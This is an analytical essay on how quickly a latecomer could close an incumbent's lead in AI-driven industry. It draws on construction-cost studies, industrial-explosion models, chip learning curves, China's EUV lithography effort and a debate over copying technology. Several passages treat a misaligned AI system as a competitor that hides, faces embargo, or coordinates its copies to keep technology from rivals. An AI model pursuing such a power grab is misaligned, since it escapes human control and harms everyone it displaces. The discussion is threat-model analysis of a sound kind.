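Each halving of the time roughly doubles the total cost and quadruples the price of saving one more month. No finite sum brings the time down to zero. The penalty may sometimes be steeper. Pacheco-de-Almeida and Zemsky report that Intel's 386 processor took 48 months and $200 million to develop, and that finishing two weeks earlier would have cost another $8.6 million. That is about 4% more money for 1% less time, whereas the formula gives about 1.2% more money for a four-year project.

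The cost also depends on the square of *Z*, which helps a latecomer. If the incumbent's example halves the latecomer's work, the latecomer can finish in about 14 months for what the incumbent paid to finish in four years.

Most real projects seem to be slow enough that building them faster would not raise their cost. Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida (2018), in *Time compression (dis)economies*, studied 459 oil and gas projects from 1997 to 2010 and found that only 12% would have cost more if the company had built them faster. On average, finishing a month sooner would have saved $6.3 million. A latecomer in a hurry could presumably cut this wasted time at no extra cost, though going faster still would become more expensive. But the study covers a mature industry with established suppliers, so it is weak evidence about building in a quarter of the usual time.

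### How long large plants take now

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report that models competition between two AI-powered economies, uses industry timelines of 2.5 to 6.5 years for semiconductor plants and 1.25 to 5.5 years for data centres. The model converts these into the rate at which a follower closes a gap in hardware. If nothing else affected the gap, half of it would close in about two to seven years.

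Companies have built the fastest AI data centres in much less time than the lower end of that range. Elon Musk's company xAI says that it got its first Colossus cluster in Memphis, with 100,000 Nvidia chips, running in 122 days in 2024, and then doubled it in another 92. It started with an empty appliance factory, bought finished chips and used mobile gas turbines until the grid could supply enough power. The 122 days therefore show how fast a rich buyer can assemble things that other companies have already made. A latecomer that also had to make the chips would have to wait for a semiconductor plant to be built.

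Tesla's Shanghai car plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, Denain and Rivière (2026) report in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI. They think a robot factory in China could realistically be built in six to nine months if cost is not a constraint, compared with two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an existing car plant in the United States can take six to ten months.

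These times apply only if the buyer's suppliers can deliver. In October 2025 SK Hynix, one of the three big makers of memory chips, said that customers had already booked its whole output for 2026. Two months later GE Vernova, which makes gas turbines for power stations, reported orders stretching into 2029. During such shortages, an incumbent that has spent two years ordering turbines and memory has a place in the queue as well as its finished factories, and a latecomer may have to outbid it or wait.

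### Robots and the gears inside them

Denain and Rivière estimate that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. They don't trust the trend, because the starting number is tiny and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Output of four-legged robots, at 81,000 and doubling every ten months, is better evidence. Output of industrial robot arms, at 570,000 a year, doubles only about every eight years.

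Denain and Rivière looked at earlier shocks to demand to see what would happen if robots suddenly became very useful. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War effort took hold, and 2.8-fold a year afterwards. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, despite wartime urgency and government money. If a similar shock hit robotics, Denain and Rivière would expect output of four-legged robots to double every five to eight months, and output of robotic arms, drones and wheeled robots to double every 10 to 16 months.

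They also found that cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful enough for a tenfold increase in robot production, and in some cases a hundredfold increase. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six. It also makes about two million cycloidal reducers a year, and a humanoid needs four. Even if all of them went to humanoids, either supply would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times the output of 2025.

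Reducers are much easier to make than chips. Making them requires accuracy to a few thousandths of a millimetre but no clean rooms, and Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output 10- to 30-fold. If the shock came at the end of 2027, they consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Most of 2028 would be spent building capacity. These estimates assume human managers, engineers and factory workers, so a very capable AI system might do better. It might also need fewer humanoids, since many jobs don't require legs.

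More robots may not help yet. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra points out that thousands of humanoids already exist but are not very useful, and she suspects the problem is their brains more than their bodies. If she is right, a latecomer with comparable intelligence would get useful work out of robots that today's owners can use only for demonstrations.

### Robots that build robots

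Denain and Rivière mostly leave out what happens when robots help to make more robots. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, calls this feedback loop, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories, an *industrial explosion* and divides it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers, for instance by watching through a phone camera and giving advice. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* estimates a factor of two for better individual work, three for better-run firms and two for office workers who move to manual jobs, and rounds the product to a tenfold rise in physical output. The factor of three is based on comparing the best firms with average ones, but some of that difference probably comes from better machines, which advice alone can't supply. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a reader passed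 on David Manheim's opposite concern, that the gain could be much larger if a few workers are many times better than the average.

In the second stage, robots replace human hands. The third stage, nanotechnology, uses extremely small machines to build a wide range of structures, because small things can copy themselves faster than large ones.

The speed at the start of the second stage matters most for a latecomer with ordinary machines. Forethought estimates it in two ways, both of which assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to run it. One way is to ask how long factories would take to produce as much capital as they contain:

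doubling time = value of the capital / value added per year.

American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. At that rate, it takes about 2.1 years to add as much value as its capital is worth. If each new factory starts producing as soon as it is finished, compounding shortens this to about 1.4 years. (The paper prints both dollar figures in billions, but they should be in trillions, since manufacturing makes up about a tenth of an economy that produced roughly $26 trillion that year. The ratio is the same either way.)

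The paper then adjusts for factors the ratio leaves out. Wages make up very roughly half the cost of making new capital, which lengthens the estimate, but automated factories can run day and night, which by the paper's estimate more than makes up for it. Better management by AI might speed up production another two to four times. The final estimate is one year or less.

The other way is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours, and twice as productively as the average worker, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price is based on spreading the factory's cost over perhaps ten years. If the robot population doubled every two years, the factory would have to pay for itself five times as fast, and building new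 factories in weeks would cost far more still. These corrections raise the estimate to between one and two years, though cheap AI labour might halve it.

Robots pay for themselves quickly because they replace expensive people, so their payback time is weak evidence of how fast mines and power stations can multiply. Forethought gives this method less weight. The paper is a research note, and its authors are not very confident in it. They estimate "the order of a year" in the main text but conclude "a few years" in the appendix.

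### Getting faster, and where that might stop

If better technology halves the cost of making a robot, the same factories can make twice as many. Forethought looked at how quickly costs had fallen in related industries as production grew, and concluded that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The only figure specific to robots came from an investment firm that didn't publish its data.

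Suppose the first doubling takes a year. At a constant pace, nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, would take nine years. If the pace doubles after every five doublings, the nine would take seven years. If it doubles after every three, they would take 5.25 years, and if it doubles after each one, they would take about two years.

Forethought bases its guess at the final doubling time on living things. Populations of fruit flies can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Both animals have brains, so Forethought treats days or weeks as a reasonable limit for machines that can rebuild an economy. It also calculates that the Earth gets enough sunlight to power about 100 trillion humanoids, a billion times as many as anyone had built, so costs could fall a long way as production grows.

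One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* asked why evolution should have found the fastest-reproducing design possible, since an engineer might do better. But robots could also multiply more slowly than rats, because rats find food and oxygen ready to use, while a population of robots has to double its mines, smelters and power supply as well.

### Counting the whole supply chain

The ratio for manufacturing has the same gap, since it includes the factories but not the mines, railways and power stations that supply them. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, filled this gap using American input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, and companion tables, which record the buildings and equipment each industry needs.

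The calculation goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In an economy with only one product, let each dollar of yearly output use up *a* dollars of materials and need *k* dollars of capital, which wears out at a rate *d*. If the economy reinvests everything left over, it grows at the rate

*g* = (1 − *a*)/*k* − *d*.

For example, if *a* = 0.5, *k* = 0.75 and *d* = 0.08, then *g* is 0.59 a year and output doubles every 14 months. With hundreds of industries, *a*, *k* and *d* become tables of numbers, and the calculation finds the mix of industries that lets them all grow together fastest.

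Binder found that a fully automated economy using the production methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year. Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes and has no workers for extra factories. An automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. At today's costs, one that ran on solar, batteries and nuclear power instead of fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

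The cost of robots has little effect on how fast industry can grow. In the series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder prices a mass-produced humanoid at $30,000 and estimates that it would pay for itself in six weeks, yet the economy would still take about a year to double. The second post, which has the same title as the series, shows that free labour would raise the growth rate only from 0.56 to 0.61 a year. A robot's payback time is therefore a poor guide to the speed of industrial growth, which weakens the second of Forethought's two estimates.

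Forethought and Binder both estimate a doubling time of about a year, but their agreement is partly coincidence. Forethought started from about two years and assumed large gains from AI management. Binder assumed no such gains, but assumed that the whole economy would shift towards machinery, metal and construction. Adapting production methods to robots would shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months, according to the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

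Building time slows this growth, and it matters more the faster everything else goes. If new plant starts producing *L* years after the economy has paid for it, the one-product growth rate *g*₀ falls to the *g* that satisfies

*g* = *g*₀e^(−*gL*).

| Delay | Doubling time when *g*₀ = 0.79 | Doubling time when production is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 1 year | 17 months | 8 months |

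Binder's figure of 0.79 is for factories that run around the clock. With a one-year delay, quadrupling the speed of production only roughly halves the doubling time. The delay in this formula is shorter than the construction time because the builder pays for materials as the work goes on. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder puts the delay at about half the construction time and expects automated crews to finish most structures in three to six months.

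### The case for slower growth

The result may be wrong even if the arithmetic is right, because a table of averages is reliable here only if every industry can expand together at roughly its present cost. If the supply of one essential input can't grow that way, the shortage will delay the other industries. The table has only 402 industries, so it can hide a critical machine inside a larger category.

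Advanced chips are the most likely bottleneck. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* argued that a very complex industry with long lead times might hold back the rest regardless of spending, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not by the first. Binder replied that chips make up a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that starting more plants earlier can make up for slow construction, but he admitted that he had not studied the industry in detail and could have missed a bottleneck. Another reader suggested that it would be much easier to expand production of older kinds of chips than of the most advanced ones.

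How much this matters depends on how much computing power an artificial worker needs. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses Joseph Carlsmith's estimate, which implies that one server, costing $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces more than a hundred workers. The plausible range for the computing power needed covers four orders of magnitude. If the true requirement is a hundred times higher than the estimate, the same server replaces only one or two workers, and chips become a very large expense.

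Tasks that machines can't yet do create a similar problem. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) includes production bottlenecks among nine counterarguments to a tenfold acceleration of growth. Jones and Tonetti measured how much automation contributed to American growth over 70 years and used the result to calibrate a model of future growth. In models like theirs, the slowest task can limit total output, as in Amdahl's law.

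Binder answers that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 could move to the remaining one. This reply is strong for a country with millions of adaptable workers, but much weaker for a misaligned system that employs few people or for a task that takes ten years to learn.

The historical record so far supports scepticism about very fast growth. An earlier report from Open Philanthropy lists the objection that no part of the economy has ever grown explosively. Forethought points out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years, but those industries were small and could draw materials and workers from the rest of the economy. No industry has yet grown that way with machines as its workforce, so the record can't show whether one could. An initial doubling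 time of one to two years looks reasonable if robots can do nearly all physical work, but is probably too short if some chips prove hard to make or some tasks hard to automate.

### Starting with the world economy or without it

Even a fully automated country could not grow at the maximum rate right away, because it would have too many shops and houses and too few machine-tool plants. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models how this mix would change, using 71 industries and holding consumption at today's level. It tracks energy production, which is slow to expand and needed by every other industry.

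| Assumption | First doubling of energy output | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal working hours | 4.3 years | 1.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Factories run around the clock | 2.4 years | 1.4 years | 1.1 years |

Including construction time lengthens the first doubling in the second row to about four years. Scrapping houses and offices for their materials would save a few months at most, because most of those materials are useless in a factory. Even a latecomer that starts with a whole modern economy would therefore grow slowly for several years before reaching the growth rates above, unless the incumbent or somebody else has already made the change and will sell to it.

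A latecomer with less than a country can still buy from one. If its own plant grows at a rate *g*, and it buys another *F* dollars of plant every year, it has after *t* years

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀e^(*gt*) + (*F*/*g*)(e^(*gt*) − 1),

where *K*₀ is what it started with. Suppose it starts with $1 billion of plant that doubles every year, and needs $1 trillion to match what the incumbent has now.

| Bought from outside each year | Years to reach $1 trillion |
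|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| $10 billion | 6 |
| $100 billion | 3 |

Outside suppliers save the best-funded latecomer in the table seven years. The same formula explains a result in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. If investors put 13% of America's GDP into an autonomous industry each year, total output would double in about five years. With only 0.1%, it would double in about 12. Cutting spending 130-fold delays the doubling by only about seven years because the new industry later does most of its own building.

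A government or large company that falls behind would resemble the last row of the table, while an AI system that has to hide or faces an embargo would be closer to the first. The incumbent can also push a rival toward the first row by buying before the rival does. Binder expects investors to bid up the price of machinery and construction work as soon as automation becomes possible, so $100 billion would buy a latecomer less factory capacity than it bought the incumbent.

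### What faster building does to the wait

Binder notes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. If the leader has that advantage when the latecomer reaches equal intelligence, the latecomer is two doubling times behind.

| Basis for the estimate | Doubling time | Wait to reach the incumbent's present stock |
|---|---|---|
| American manufacturing, before adjustments | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
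| Binder, methods of 2017 | 1 year | 2 years |
| Binder, methods adapted to robots | 4–8 months | 8–16 months |
| As fast as rats breed | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |

Faster building can cut the latecomer's wait from years to months. But the incumbent also builds faster, and it stays four times larger than the latecomer as long as both grow at the same rate.

An incumbent's factories may grow faster than a latecomer's. If robots become cheaper only with a builder's own experience, and their cost halves after three doublings of that experience, an incumbent two doublings ahead makes them for about 37% less. Its plant would double in under eight months, while the latecomer's would take 12. The difference disappears if the latecomer can buy the same machines or copy the designs.

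A latecomer that copies the design must still use older machines to build its first new ones. If the incumbent's best factories double in number every three months, and the latecomer needs nine months to build its first with ordinary cranes and machine tools, the incumbent will have eight times as many of these factories when the latecomer's opens as it had when construction began.

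## How a lead in data and factories is lost

An incumbent can lose its lead even to a latecomer that builds no faster. The latecomer may copy what the incumbent has learned, the incumbent may forget it, or a new technology may make that knowledge worthless.

### Copying files, factories and skill

Files are the easiest part of a lead to copy. If the latecomer steals the incumbent's battery records, it learns within minutes which chemistry works, a result that took the incumbent 390 days. If it also steals the factory drawings, it can skip the design work, but it still has to build the factories.

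The files may also leave out *tacit knowledge*, which is skill that nobody has written down, often because the people who have it can't fully explain what they do. A welder may be able to tell from the sound of the arc that a joint is going wrong, but a beginner with the same manual will spoil many joints before learning to do so.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons designers depend heavily on judgement gained from earlier designs and tests. They argued that if a whole generation of designers retired without successors, the world could partly lose the ability to make the weapons.

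The early bomb programmes give some support to the idea that a country that knows how to build a bomb still needs years to build one. The United States tested its first bomb about three years after the Manhattan Project began in 1942. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of that bomb from its spies, but still took four years from 1945 to test its own. Britain had sent physicists to work on the American project, but took more than five years after its decision in January 1947 to build a bomb.

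A design alone was clearly not enough, but these delays don't prove that the followers lacked skill. Much of the time may have gone into building industrial plants. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build a reactor before it had any plutonium to test, and Britain had far less money than the United States.

Tacit knowledge could be easier to steal from an AI system than from people. If the incumbent trains its models on records of its own work, much of its unwritten skill ends up in the models' parameters, and a thief who copies those parameters gets all of it at once. Some skill would stay tied to particular machines, such as knowing which settings make up for one furnace's uneven heat.

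### What memory-chip makers learned from one another

Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured how much of one firm's experience reaches its rivals. They studied memory chips. Early in a chip's life, as much as 90% of the output can be faulty, but with experience the failure rate can fall below 10%.

Irwin and Klenow had quarterly prices and shipments from 1974 to 1992 for 32 firms and seven generations of chip. They had no figures for costs, so they inferred them. In their model,

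cost = price × (1 − market share / 1.8),

where 1.8 measures how strongly buyers respond to price. A firm with 18% of the market then has costs equal to 90% of the price. (Cost here already allows for the future savings that come from practice.) They then estimated how costs fell with experience, which they counted as

experience = own past output + *s* × other firms' past output.

The estimates of *s* averaged about 0.3, on a scale where zero means a firm learns only from its own production and one means it learns as much from a rival's chips as from its own. A firm therefore learned roughly three times as much from each chip it made as from each chip a rival made. It learned as much from rivals abroad as from rivals at home. Each doubling of experience reduced costs by about 20%.

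Suppose the incumbent always stays 100 million chips ahead of the latecomer.

| Latecomer's output so far | Incumbent's output so far | Latecomer's extra cost if *s* = 0 | Latecomer's extra cost if *s* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 101 million | 342% | 46% |
| 50 million | 150 million | 42% | 19% |
| 200 million | 300 million | 14% | 7% |

Spillover, knowledge that one party pays for and another benefits from, removes most of the latecomer's disadvantage at the start. The latecomer's own practice then removes most of the rest, although the gap in chips never changes.

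The estimates depend on the model of competition, and for some chip generations they are unreliable. When Irwin and Klenow allowed for steady technical progress over time, the estimated learning rate for the one-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1%. The data for that generation can't separate the effect of practice from the passage of time.

Irwin and Klenow also couldn't tell how the knowledge spread between firms. Engineers may have changed jobs or talked to engineers at other firms, or the firms may have run joint ventures. An AI system that runs its own factories has no engineers for a rival to hire, so 0.3 may be too high for that kind of incumbent.

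Knowledge can be hard to move even inside one company, although IBM engineers quoted by Irwin and Klenow reported that an improvement at one plant spread to the others very quickly. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Hatch and Mowery, 1998) found that some of what engineers learn while developing a process is specific to the place where they develop it, and the company loses that part when it moves the process. Intel deals with this through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which new factories use the same machines and settings as the first one, even in details that look irrelevant, because nobody can be sure which details matter. A latecomer with the incumbent's files could do the same if it could get the same machines.

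Hatch and Mowery also found that costs fell because engineers deliberately improved the process, and did not fall automatically as output rose. A very capable AI system might therefore learn more from each chip than those engineers did. If both parties have such a system, though, the incumbent has also learned more from its own chips.

### Why advanced weapons became harder to copy

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, a 2019 article by Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, argues that the most advanced weapons have become much harder to copy because they are more complex. It reports that a military aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The number of possible interactions between pairs of parts grows even faster, from about 45,000 with 300 parts to about 45 billion with 300,000. Most pairs never affect each other, but engineers have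 to find the ones that do, and much of what they learn never gets into the drawings.

Gilli and Gilli compared two attempts to match a rival's weapon. Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship that outclassed all earlier ones, in 1906, and Germany had a battleship of the same type in service within three years. China, by contrast, had tried for many years, with a great deal of espionage, to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, but its J-20 still had serious problems, especially with its engines.

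Chinese engines have since replaced the Russian ones in newer J-20s, and two new tailless Chinese combat aircraft were seen flying in December 2024. Outside analysts think China now has more J-20s than the United States has F-22s, though this was much easier because the United States stopped making F-22s in 2011. The J-20 entered service about 12 years after the F-22, so Gilli and Gilli were right that copying takes a long time, but the lead was less durable than their title might suggest. It is not publicly known which aircraft would win in combat.

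### The machines that print advanced chips

Lithography is a stronger case for their argument. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The most advanced chips need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. In each machine, a laser hits drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off EUV light, and extremely precise mirrors focus that light. A machine contains more than 100,000 components, and ASML relies on 5,100 suppliers, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026).

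ASML built its first working prototype of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in 2001 and shipped early machines in 2006, but nobody sold chips made with EUV until 2019. The company has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported, citing anonymous sources, that a secret laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV lithography machine earlier that year, about six years after the government programme behind it began. The sources said the prototype had produced EUV light but had not made a working chip, and that it filled most of a factory floor, whereas ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus.

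| What the project needed | How it got it | What was still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the method works | ASML's machines were already on sale elsewhere | Nothing |
| Know-how | It hired former ASML engineers, and about 100 graduates took machines apart | Experience of making and running many machines |
| Components | It salvaged older ASML machines and bought parts second-hand | A supply large enough for regular production |
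| Light | Chinese institutes built the source and fitted it to the optics | Enough power and endurance |
| Mirrors | Chinese institutes worked on their own | The accuracy of mirrors from ASML's German supplier, Zeiss |
| Working chips | No one could hire or salvage these | The whole task |

Reuters' sources thought that reverse-engineering would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. The project therefore depended on recruiting an incumbent's former employees, which rivals could not do if the incumbent had no human staff. The project also made tacit knowledge easier to pass on, because cameras over the graduates' desks recorded how they dismantled and reassembled each part.

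The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, while people close to the project considered 2030 more realistic. In July 2026, Reuters still described the machine as years from production. In October, a different Chinese company, Langdao Silex, exhibited its own prototype light source. According to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026), it produced more than 15 watts and ran continuously for more than 100 hours. Chip factories need hundreds of watts from a source that runs reliably for much longer. The company's staff expected series production in three to five years.

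Outside experts are more doubtful. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, says China announced a less advanced lithography machine a few years ago, but he has yet to hear of its use in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*). He suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade other countries to lift their export restrictions. The bank UBS considers a Chinese EUV machine unlikely within ten years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Low and colleagues expect large-scale commercial use in the late 2030s.

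Low and colleagues forecast that China will take about 13 years to get from a prototype to commercial chips, compared with ASML's 18. If the forecast is right, hiring ASML's engineers and knowing that the method works will have saved only about a quarter of the time. But they based the forecast on ASML's history, so it isn't independent evidence of how much time a follower saves.

ASML and Zeiss give similar estimates of the gap, though both have a commercial interest in the question. *Machine EUV* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that the head of Zeiss thinks China is about 15 years behind. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, put the lag at 10 to 15 years in November 2026, according to 快科技's *中国距离EUV光刻机还有多远！* (2026). Low and colleagues note that ASML gave the same range in 2024. Either the lag has barely changed in two years because ASML has also advanced, or the range is too rough to show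 a change.

An AI system at least as capable as these engineers could surely shorten the design work. It would have more trouble speeding up production of the mirrors, which take months to make. If each round of polishing a set, measuring it and correcting the method takes six months, and the makers need six rounds, the mirrors alone take three years. Endurance tests of the light source would take time too. Nobody has published an estimate of how many of ASML's 18 years went into steps like these.

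### Making chips without the missing machine

China has found a partial substitute, much as Canon did when it designed copiers that needed little servicing. Older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of a longer wavelength, so they can't print the finest patterns in one exposure, but a chipmaker can split a fine pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another.

According to Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing*, a 2023 Huawei phone contained a 7-nanometre-class chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV. The Taiwanese company TSMC had begun making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind. SMIC has since come close to the density of the next class, 5-nanometre. Chris Mack, a lithography expert quoted in the article, says three DUV exposures cost about as much as one EUV exposure,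 and four cost more.

Extra exposures also create more chances for mistakes. Suppose each exposure ruins 2% of the chips, and a chip has ten very fine layers. Then 82% of the chips survive with one exposure per layer, but only 45% survive with four. The latecomer gets its chips years earlier than by waiting for an EUV machine, but it needs nearly twice as many silicon wafers and four times as many exposures on each one.

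China also needs the older DUV machines. It still buys many of them from ASML, but Fouquet says the machines ASML sells there use a 2015 design that the company has since updated eight times. Reuters reported in July 2026 that China had begun producing its own immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind of DUV machine. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five a year, compared with ASML's 130. UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, while Low and colleagues expect large-scale use for 7-nanometre chips only in the mid-2030s.

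ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2025, expects to deliver about 65 in 2026 and plans to deliver more than 80 in 2027. China's first commercial EUV machine will match the kind ASML was making in 2019, but China will still be hundreds of machines behind.

### Forgetting how to build an aircraft

A company can also lose experience without a rival doing anything. Benkard (1999), in *Learning and Forgetting*, used Lockheed's costs to show that planes do not always become cheaper to build as a company builds more of them. When Lockheed cut production of its L-1011 airliner in the 1970s, each plane began to take more labour again. A model in which experience fades fitted the data much better than one in which it lasts. Benkard's estimates imply that Lockheed lost roughly 40% of its experience every year. Some of this experience also did not carry over from one version of the aircraft to the next.

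Forgetting on that scale severely limits a head start. If a company keeps 60% of its experience each year, then

experience next year = 0.6 × experience this year + aircraft built in the year.

A company that builds 50 aircraft a year never accumulates more than the equivalent of 125 aircraft of experience, however long it continues. Suppose an incumbent starts ten years before a latecomer and both build at the same rate.

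| Years the latecomer has been building | Its experience as a share of the incumbent's, if nobody forgets | Its share if both forget 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 40% |
| 3 | 23% | 79% |
| 5 | 33% | 92% |

Other economists doubt that Lockheed forgot so much. A Minneapolis Fed article describes research on strikes at two aircraft makers. Workers left the L-1011 and MD-80 production lines, but managers stayed and worked on the planes themselves. Costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. If managers hold much of the knowledge, a company may keep most of it when workers leave, and Lockheed's costs may have risen for other reasons, such as the disruption of slowing a production line. Strikes are much shorter than the years of low production that Benkard studied, so this research doesn't rule out slower forgetting.

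An AI system that recorded every setting and movement would remove the most obvious cause, the loss of knowledge when workers retire or change jobs. But a record contains only what somebody thought to measure. American factories made a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for nuclear warheads until 1989. When they tried to make it again after 2000, few records remained and nearly all the experienced staff had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product was not good enough. They eventually discovered that Fogbank needed an impurity that the old raw material had contained and the new process removed. The original workers had never known this, so even a complete record of their knowledge would not have revealed it.

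Denser sensors and stored samples of every ingredient would make this kind of loss rarer, but they would not stop machines from wearing out or suppliers from closing. An AI-run factory would probably lose far less knowledge than Lockheed did, and its lead in experience would last longer than the right-hand column of the table suggests.

Forgetting doesn't always help the follower. Besanko, Doraszelski and colleagues modelled firms that both learn and forget, and found that forgetting can lead to aggressive pricing and a market that one firm dominates, rather than simply cancelling learning. A leader has a reason to sell cheaply and take its rival's orders, because a rival with no orders loses its experience. A latecomer with perfect records would be safe from that tactic, though it could still run out of money.

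### When old experience stops mattering

The incumbent can keep all its data and still lose its lead if that data is no longer useful. Suppose it has run 10,000 tests on batteries with liquid electrolytes, and solid-electrolyte batteries then replace them. Its results on how the liquid breaks down are now almost worthless, but its results on how the metal casing corrodes, or how drivers charge their cars, may be as useful as before.

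Irwin and Klenow found that experience often didn't carry over through a change of this kind. Experience with the previous generation of memory chip noticeably reduced costs in only two of seven generations. When 64-kilobit chips followed 16-kilobit ones, seven firms entered the market and five left. Each generation lasted three to five years, so a lead in one usually didn't last long.

Benkard's finding that an aircraft maker keeps part of its experience falls between a complete reset and a complete transfer. If a share *φ* of old experience applies to the new product, an old lead of *G* units becomes a lead of

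*φ* × *G*.

An incumbent that is 100 million chips ahead keeps a lead of 70 million if *φ* is 0.7 and no lead if *φ* is zero. It may gain a new lead by starting on the next generation first, but that lead is only as long as its head start on that generation, however long it worked on earlier ones.

A new generation of technology gives rivals a fresh start only if they have the tools to use it. Newcomers to memory chips could start with modern machines because specialist suppliers sold most of the equipment. The move to EUV made some old experience less useful, but it left Chinese chipmakers in a worse position. TSMC and other ASML customers can now make chips that SMIC, which lacks EUV machines, can't easily match.

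ASML itself trailed the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon in the lithography market in the 1990s, then overtook them despite their experience with older machines. A latecomer to AI-run industry might likewise do better to work on the next kind of factory than to copy the current one. That would be hard if the next kind needs parts that only the current kind can make.

Data about the world stay useful longer than data about a product. The density of copper, the strength of a steel after 30 years of heat and the layout of a city's streets don't depend on which robot is popular, although the streets do change.

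### Whether a copier can keep up with an AI-driven leader

People disagree about whether copying could erode the lead of an AI-driven economy. Tom Davidson, in Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, expects technology to spread unless the leader makes a large effort to prevent it. Others can copy technology the leader had to discover by taking apart the robots and chips it sells. The leader would also have strong reasons to sell, because most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside any one country, and AI systems would be most profitable working with them. For example, if American AI helped German factories build new robots, the robots would be in Germany from the start.

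Davidson thinks a leader could stop this only with tight coordination, which competing companies would resist. He suggests that a small group that had seized power, for example, might manage it. A single misaligned AI system might too, since its copies could all work towards the same goal and none would need to sell its secrets for profit. It would still have to give up the money, materials and factories it could have gained from those sales.

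Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that leaks and reverse-engineering happen at human speed. If a leader's technology advanced 100 times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months or years to take a product apart and copy it, and the copy would be obsolete by the time it was ready. Spies would also learn less, because no human would know the important secrets. Chinese EUV research supports this last point, since it relied heavily on former ASML employees.

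Davidson asked why AI should speed up invention more than copying, since a copier starts with the finished product. Kokotajlo explained that he had assumed only one side had advanced AI. He agreed that if the other side had an equally capable AI workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention. His main objection is therefore much weaker when the latecomer has comparable intelligence, although his point about the lack of people to recruit still applies.

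Equal intelligence doesn't speed up construction. Suppose the incumbent releases a new robot every six months, and the latecomer tries to produce one of them itself.

| Latecomer | Working out the design | Building the plant | Delay after the robot's release | Newer robots released by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human engineers with a robot to take apart | 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 8 |
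| Equally intelligent AI with a robot to take apart | 2 months | 9 months | 11 months | 1 |
| Equally intelligent AI that steals each design as soon as it is finished | None | 9 months, alongside the incumbent | None | 0 |

The latecomer in the middle row could save at most two of its 11 months by being even cleverer. The thief in the bottom row would match each release only if it had enough machine tools and materials to build at the same time as the incumbent, and even then it might make fewer robots.

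Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagree about how much time rivals would have to catch up. Davidson thinks progress in AI software may slow before the industrial boom ends, so other countries could obtain equally good AI with years of building still to come. Kokotajlo expects the software progress and the boom to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival six months behind had caught up in intelligence, the leader might already control more than half of the world's useful production. Davidson considers growth that fast possible but is less confident of it.

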